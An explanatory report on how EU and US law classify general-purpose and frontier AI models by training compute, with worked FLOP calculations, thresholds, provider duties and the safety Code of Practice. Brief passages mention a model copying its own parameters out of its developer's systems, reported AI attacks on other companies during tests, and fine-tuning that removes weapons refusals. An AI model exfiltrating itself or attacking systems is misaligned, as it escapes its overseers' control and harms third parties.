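# How the law categorises general-purpose and frontier AI models, and how proposals to pause training compare

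## Models, training compute and the ways a law can sort them

Several governments now treat the most powerful artificial intelligence models as a separate legal class. The European Union does so in its AI Act, South Korea in a national AI law, and California and New York in statutes passed in 2025. These laws define the class mostly by a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of models above the threshold have duties such as documenting the model, assessing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

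Campaigners and researchers have proposed halting the largest training runs, capping their size or slowing them down, and many of these proposals would set their threshold using the same count of operations. Whether existing law could be used to implement such a pause depends a good deal on what counts as one model, when its lifecycle begins and which operations are included in the total.

### Models and systems

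A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, plus a specification of how to combine them with an input. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a model as trained parameters and their architecture. It defines a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

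To separate the model from the rest of the system, Sun and colleagues classified each part of a typical language system. They count the parameters as part of the model, along with any adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters that a developer attaches to an existing model to specialise it cheaply. They exclude the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation and any database in which the system looks up documents. Filters that block harmful inputs or outputs are harder to classify, since some contain trained parameters of their own.

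The border between a model and the application built on it can decide who is held responsible for a harm. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted a chat application's developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and lifted the ban once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. The data may well have already affected the model's parameters, which the disclosures could not change.

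### The stages of a model's life

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, images or other data. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

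Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and is rewarded for good ones, based on human ratings or automatic checks, such as whether a proof holds or code runs. Developers usually alternate between these techniques and rounds of testing.

The company may then put the model to internal use, for instance to write code, and this can begin long before any outsider sees the model. Release means giving others access, either by publishing the parameters for download or by letting customers send requests to the developer's servers. Inference means running the finished model. Every user question uses some computation, none of which counts as training. This exclusion matters more now because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have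 come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during inference, rather than from larger models alone.

Since developers keep revising their models, a law also has to set out when a revision becomes a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, and treat everything the same company later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. On that reading, a developer cannot reset the count of training compute by renaming a fine-tuned version.

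### Foundation, general-purpose and frontier

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the name refers to its role as a base for other products. "General-purpose" describes the breadth of what a model can do. In practice the two terms cover nearly the same models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines one in terms of the other. Sources still differ on which models qualify. That report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, whereas the European Commission's rule of thumb covers models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video.

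In ordinary use, a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day, so a model stops being one as better models arrive. US frontier laws instead set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, and a model above it remains a frontier model in law even after the field has overtaken it. Under these statutes every frontier model is a foundation model, but most foundation models fall well below the threshold. Commentators often blur the two terms. *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's analysis of the California and New York statutes, refers to "foundation or frontier models" as a single group.

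### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Both units appear in policy and are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism to halt large training runs, and cites 10^25 FLOP as a possible ceiling on a run and 10^20 FLOPS as a possible trigger for scrutiny of a cluster. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours.

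For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through the model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

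Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a higher training compute figure than a larger one. In the same set of examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

The estimate omits the work of relating each token to the others in its context, which is the stretch of text the model takes in at once. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues analyse, the ratio of this work to the main term is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent a token). For a model 8,000 numbers wide, contexts of 8,000 tokens add about 8 per cent, and contexts of 96,000 tokens would double the total if the developer used them throughout training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark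 for research on how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of 6 but adds a term for sequence length.

The European Commission recommends the short formula and tries to keep the condition for using it, but its footnote compares the context length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. Any model with a billion parameters meets that condition at any plausible context length, so the condition has no practical effect.

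Mixture-of-experts models need a different adjustment. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its parameters are not used for any given token. The estimate should therefore use active parameters, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, defines as the shared parameters plus those of the experts that a token passes through. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token, needs ten times as much. The inactive experts still matter when deciding what counts as one model. Sun and colleagues treat the whole assembly as a single model because the experts cannot do the job separately.

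The legal total can also be larger than the formula suggests. For its test of the most powerful models, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, from pre-training through fine-tuning. That includes the computation used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The total excludes safety testing, experiments that only taught the staff something, and the original training of a "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The developer's estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent.

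### Four example models

Four invented models make the legal thresholds easier to compare. All are dense language models, and the figures come directly from the formula. The last column assumes 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 75 minutes |
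| Model 2 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 18 days |
| Model 3 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 110 days |
| Model 4 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 347 days |

Model 1 was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's approximate threshold for a general-purpose model. Model 2 was trained with more than that but less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which EU law presumes systemic risk. Model 3 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but less than the American threshold of 10^26. Model 4 exceeds all three thresholds.

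An error of 30 per cent would not change how the first three models are classified. It could change the classification of Model 4, whose true figure could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to about 1.6 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

### From operations to chips and days

A developer can also work out training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission accepts this method alongside the formula. It takes the peak speed of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, to be 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak, partly because they wait for data from memory and from one another. At about 40 per cent of its peak, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

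A hundred thousand such chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A thousand of them finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The two runs are very different for anyone who wants to enforce a limit, because the larger one needs one of the world's big data centres and the smaller one needs a cluster that many companies could rent.

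Estimates of training compute also depend on the share of peak speed that the chips are assumed to reach. The European Commission assumes 50 per cent when it estimates that a small language model used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 40 per cent would lower that estimate by a fifth.

### Five ways to sort models

Compute is only one of the tests that a legislature can choose.

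- Training compute: the law sets a number of operations, and a developer can tell before the run starts whether the model will exceed it.
- Measured capability: regulators or developers test what the model can do, which ties the duty closely to the danger but usually has to wait until there is a model to test.
- Reach: the duty depends on how many people or businesses use the model, or on how far its effects spread through a market.
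- Developer size: only companies above a certain revenue or spending carry the duty, so a university and a large company with identical models may face different rules.
- Intended use: the law looks at the task, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, whatever the size of the model behind it.

The compute and reach tests can rank models in opposite orders. Model 2, which is part of an application with a hundred million users, ranks low on compute and high on reach, while the reverse is true of Model 4, which a laboratory uses internally.

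Al Ramiah and colleagues want a pause to depend on compute because it is an objective quantity that regulators can act on before a dangerous capability exists. They argue that capability tests find only the dangers that someone thought to look for. However, they concede that better algorithms will keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance, so they propose that regulators lower the threshold when capability tests show that a new model matches an older one with less compute. The European Commission also bases its rule of thumb on training compute, though it calls this measure "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

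A legislature can use more than one test. US frontier laws add a test of company size to the compute threshold and reserve their heavier duties for developers that meet both. EU law lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

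## The general-purpose AI model in EU law

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A large language model did not fit these categories because it has no single purpose. Its developer might sell access to a bank, a school and a games studio without knowing what any of them would build. If the bank built a credit-scoring tool on the model, the bank would have been responsible for the tool, though it had not trained the model and probably could not examine it.

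On 6 December 2022, national governments in the Council of the EU agreed on a text that extended the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems" if a customer might put them to a high-risk use. The text defined such systems as those for broadly useful functions, such as translation or speech recognition. The Commission was to work out the details later. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

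OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). In June of that year, the European Parliament adopted its own position, which included duties for developers of "foundation models", whatever the models were eventually used for. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database. If the model generated content, they would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. In December 2023, negotiators settled on a final text that kept Parliament's idea of regulating the model itself. They renamed it a "general-purpose AI model" and applied the duties on risk only to the most powerful models.

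### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in Article 3(63) of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. The amendments have applied since 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, help explain some of the definition's phrases.

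- "An AI model": the duties concern the trained model, separately from any application that contains it.
- "Trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale": in self-supervised training, such as next-token prediction, the data itself supplies the correct answers. The word "including" comes before this phrase, so it describes a typical case and is not a requirement. Recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning.
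- "Displays significant generality": the Act has no definition of this. Recital 98 comes closest, since it covers models with at least a billion parameters and self-supervised training on "a large amount of data", but it contains no figure for the data. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the standard is deliberately broad because its meaning is likely to evolve.
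- "Capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks": this reverses the approach of 2021, because the test is what the model can do and not what its developer meant it for. A company that sells a broadly capable model only as a tutor for schoolchildren still has a general-purpose model.
- "Regardless of the way the model is placed on the market": downloads, remote access and physical copies all count.
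- "Can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications": the possibility is enough, so a developer gains nothing by building the model only into its own products.
- The exception: the definition leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Recital 97* confines this to models with no other use, and the exception ends when the developer markets the model.

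The duties fall on the model's "provider", the company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company or person counts as a provider even if the model is free or they are based outside the EU. The European Commission considers that a company also places a model on the market when it uses the model internally, if that use is essential to a service it offers to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer based outside the EU can avoid the duties by clearly excluding use in the EU. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider.

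For most general-purpose models, a training run does not by itself trigger any duty. The duties begin when the model reaches the market, after the training that a moratorium would target. Only models with systemic risk bring an earlier duty, which is to notify the Commission.

### The 10^23 rule of thumb

A developer may not be able to tell from these phrases whether a particular model qualifies, so the Commission added a numerical test in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text (including code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

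The compute figure combines the two conditions in recital 98, a billion parameters and a large amount of data, into one number. By the 6ND formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

The Commission considers this much compute typical for models of that size trained on large amounts of data. It bases that view on eight real but unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and argues that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators also qualify because people can use their output for many different tasks.

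For this test, developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The wider total, which includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, is used only to assess systemic risk. A developer that uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to generate synthetic training data and 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train the model is therefore below the threshold, even though its total is 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

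In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a figure ten times lower, 10^22 FLOP, which a model with a billion parameters reaches after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. According to a footnote in the final guidelines, the reference examples behind that figure included several models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. The Commission raised the figure because it decided these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

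That explanation is about who trains models rather than what the models can do. If a university and a company each train a billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the two models may well be equally versatile. The higher threshold spares many small developers some paperwork, but it is a worse guide to how general a model is.

The Commission also softened the test. In April it proposed presuming that a model above the threshold was general-purpose and a model below it was not, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The final guidelines treat the threshold as an "indicative criterion", which allows exceptions in both directions. When they came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this scale and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

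The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts or providers. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and judges would start from Article 3(63) and the recitals, which contain no FLOP figure for general-purpose models. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees with them may have to litigate.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model solely to transcribe speech. The model passes the numerical test because it generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute. The European Commission still concludes that it is not a general-purpose model, because transcription is the only task it performs competently. In one of its April examples, however, the Commission concluded that a model trained only on speech should count as general-purpose because, on benchmarks, it handled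 about as many tasks as general-purpose text models.

The Commission takes the same view of a model that makes songs from text prompts. Sung lyrics count as speech, so such a model passes the numerical test if it is large enough, but the Commission regards making music as a narrow task.

The reasoning is less convincing here than in the transcription case. A text-to-image generator also does only one thing, but the Commission counts it as general-purpose because pictures have many uses. Songs have many uses too, from advertisements to film soundtracks, and recital 99 lists audio alongside text, images and video as examples of flexible content. A court that relied on the recital might well put song and image generators in the same category.

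The guidelines also appear to contain a drafting error. The Commission says that a model that only increases the resolution of images passes the numerical test because it generates images, and fails to qualify only because its task is narrow. But the final test covers image models only if they generate images from text, and this model does not. The April version covered any model that generates images, so the Commission probably carried the example over without adjusting it. The model is outside the category either way, as are models that only play chess or predict the weather.

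Model 1, with 3 billion parameters and 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, is above the April figure and well below the final one. Recital 98 arguably supports including it, since it has three times the required parameters. It is debatable whether its 1 trillion training tokens are "a large amount of data", given that the language models in the Commission's calculations were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion. Its developer can reasonably treat it as outside the category unless tests show that it handles a wide range of tasks competently. That could happen if Model 1 was trained to imitate a much larger model, because its abilities might then exceed what its own compute suggests.

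Model 2 clearly qualifies as a general-purpose AI model. It generates text, its developer trained it on broad data, and its training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 63 times the threshold. Models 3 and 4 also qualify, and the law presumes they carry systemic risk.

### What providers have to do

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- Keep technical documentation, covering the model's design, training, testing, computing resources and energy consumption, and hand it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, on request.
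- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to integrate it.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the works that rightholders have reserved.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, for which the Commission issued a template on 24 July 2025, as Paul, Weiss report.

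Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026.

A provider can use one copyright policy for all its models, but each model needs its own documentation and summary. The provider must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them if that would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

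A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by other adequate means. The original Act let the Commission give such a code general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in the 2026 amendments, partly on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect.

All four duties concern information and copyright. A provider that meets them may train a model of any size without prior approval.

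### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint an EU representative. The Commission reasons that a published model is already fairly transparent. But publication reveals little about the training data, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

To qualify, the provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must also publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use, and it must not charge for any of this. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

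The Commission interprets charging for a model broadly. Offering the model only on the provider's own website, alongside paid advertisements, counts as charging. So does collecting users' personal data, unless the provider needs it strictly for security and makes no commercial gain from it. Providers may sell optional support as long as the model works without it. The April paper was stricter and generally treated paid technical support as monetisation.

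The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. One paragraph rules out any limits on use beyond crediting the author and keeping the same distribution terms. Another allows proportionate terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer that wants to stop people from using its model to build weapons can probably rely on the second paragraph.

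The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of Model 2 could publish it under a suitable licence and would then have to provide only the copyright policy and the summary. The developer of Model 3 would not be exempted by doing the same unless it persuaded the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. Under Recital 97, such changes can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify how large they must be. The Commission considers that whoever modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

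In the 6ND formula, N stays the same if the modifier trains all of the parameters. The modification therefore passes the test's threshold of one third of the original compute when it uses more than one third of the original number of tokens. For Model 3, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion tokens, which would take 10,000 chips about 37 days.

If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

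| Original model | Threshold if its compute is known | Threshold if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (79 billion tokens) |
| Model 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP (5.2 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (1.4 trillion tokens) |
| Model 4 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP (6.7 trillion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (560 billion tokens) |

In all three cases the modifier is worse off if it doesn't know the original model's training compute. With Model 2 the difference is a factor of 63, which is enough to impose legal duties on an ordinary large fine-tuning project. The Act does little to help, because the European Commission's list requires providers to document computing resources for the authorities but not to disclose them to companies building on the model. A modifier that knows the numbers of parameters and tokens can estimate the compute itself.

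The April paper set fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. A modifier of Model 2 would have crossed the lower threshold after training on roughly 7 billion tokens. The Commission switched to a relative test because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have penalised people who modify large models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the April paper also applied the one-third thresholds to a developer's revisions of its own model, whereas the final rule covers only other companies.

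A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model has systemic risk, as Model 3 does. In that case, the modified version is presumed to carry the same risk, and the modifier takes on all the duties for it. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer usually keeps control of the parameters, and the Commission may then regard the developer as the modifier.

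The Commission's question-and-answer page presents one third as a firm threshold, and modifiers become providers only above it. The guidelines themselves are more flexible, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons needs very little compute, yet it could greatly change the systemic risk. The Commission could treat the company responsible as a provider under the wording of the guidelines, but a series of small modifications by different companies would be harder to catch. The Commission currently expects few modifications of any kind to reach the one-third threshold.

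## General-purpose models with systemic risk in EU law

The AI Act applies its safety duties only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through the many products that companies build on one model.

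High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. The Act's compute threshold, however, is a fixed number, so a model can exceed it and still be well behind the most advanced models, or fall below it and be level with them.

### Two routes into the category

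Under the first route in Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can specify the benchmarks, but the July 2026 text of the Act still contains none. In practice, classification depends on a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut, that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. There is no opposite presumption for models trained with less compute, which may still have high-impact capabilities.

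The second route is designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a body of 60 experts according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account:

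- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- the kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
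- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights and sets no minimum score, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they reserve chips well in advance and can usually tell whether the run will exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if it becomes clear that the model will exceed the threshold.

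On the 10,000-chip cluster used for the example models, Model 3 reaches 10^25 FLOP on about day 29 of a 110-day run. If its developer makes the estimate on the day training starts, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. That deadline falls about two weeks before the model reaches the threshold and three months before the run ends. The developer doesn't have to stop training while it waits for a reply.

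The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. A developer that starts from an existing model's parameters, or merges several models, must include the compute that went into them. If another company trains Model 2 (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) with a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it normally becomes the provider of the modified model because it has used more than a third of the original compute. The cumulative total is then 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

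It is less clear whether training after release counts towards the compute threshold. The Commission wants providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, but recital 111 refers to methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". A provider whose model exceeds the threshold only because of fine-tuning after release could cite the recital in its defence.

### Contesting the classification

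A provider can submit arguments against the classification along with its notification. It can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

For the first argument, the European Commission asks providers for actual benchmark results or forecasts, which a provider might extrapolate from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, the expected context length and the tools the model will use. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

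A provider can't use safeguards, such as a promise to filter dangerous requests, to support either argument against classification, because the Commission considers that the risk still exists and needs continuous management. If safeguards counted, a provider that installed them could escape the duty to maintain them.

This evidence is hard to assess when a provider notifies the Commission before training, because there is no finished model to test and both sides have to rely on forecasts. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. A model that performs much better than its developer predicted could therefore come back into the category.

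Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. Once the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, though it can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

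*Article 52* allows the provider of a designated model to ask the European Commission for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any decision to maintain the designation. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the category through the compute presumption and that newer models have since overtaken. This omission is odd because the underlying standard is relative and every leading model eventually falls behind.

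The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that exceeds the threshold, it can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to do so by delegated act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks or revise the criteria in Annex XIII.

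The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the original threshold. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed it between then and December 2026. Its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has been studying how to classify these models, and the Commission has said it intends to clarify the classification further.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption for Model 3 but probably keep it for Model 4. Adding a capability benchmark would better address efficient models, because it could apply to a model regardless of how much compute its developer used.

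### The Article 55 duties

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties beyond those on documentation and copyright. The first is to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously.

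Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing, marketing or using the model. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission interprets the duty to manage risk as continuous, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. It expects this work to start during the large pre-training run, but a company that hasn't yet placed the model on the market could argue that it isn't a provider and that Article 55 doesn't bind it yet.

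Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The AI Office adds serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as theft of its parameters, a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems, and cyberattacks. It isn't clear whether these cyberattacks are only those on the model or also those by it. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Including both kinds of attack fits the purpose of the duty better.

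### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts addressed these questions in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a safety and security chapter for those with systemic risk. The safety chapter contains ten commitments, which amount to roughly this sequence:

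1. The company writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are mandatory for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. It must normally involve independent external evaluators too.
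4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it set in advance. These include tiers of risk, usually defined by what the model can do, and a safety margin.
5. It adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data or giving only some users access, and protects the parameters from theft.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report with its results and reasoning, normally before it places the model on the market.
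7. After release, it monitors the model, updates the report and reports serious incidents.

Under the fourth step, signatories agree to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The weakness is that each company writes its own acceptance criteria. The AI Office can challenge criteria that look too lenient, but the Code has no common limit that the Office could apply to every company.

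The Code is more precise about incidents. A company has two days to send an initial report on serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and gives a checklist for implementing it. The four responsibilities are overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and giving assurance that the process works. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy risk culture.

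Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

Signing the Code gives a company some practical benefits. The Commission focuses on whether the signatory follows the Code, and may count its commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign may need to compare their own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information. But following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only following harmonised European standards would create that presumption.

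### The example models

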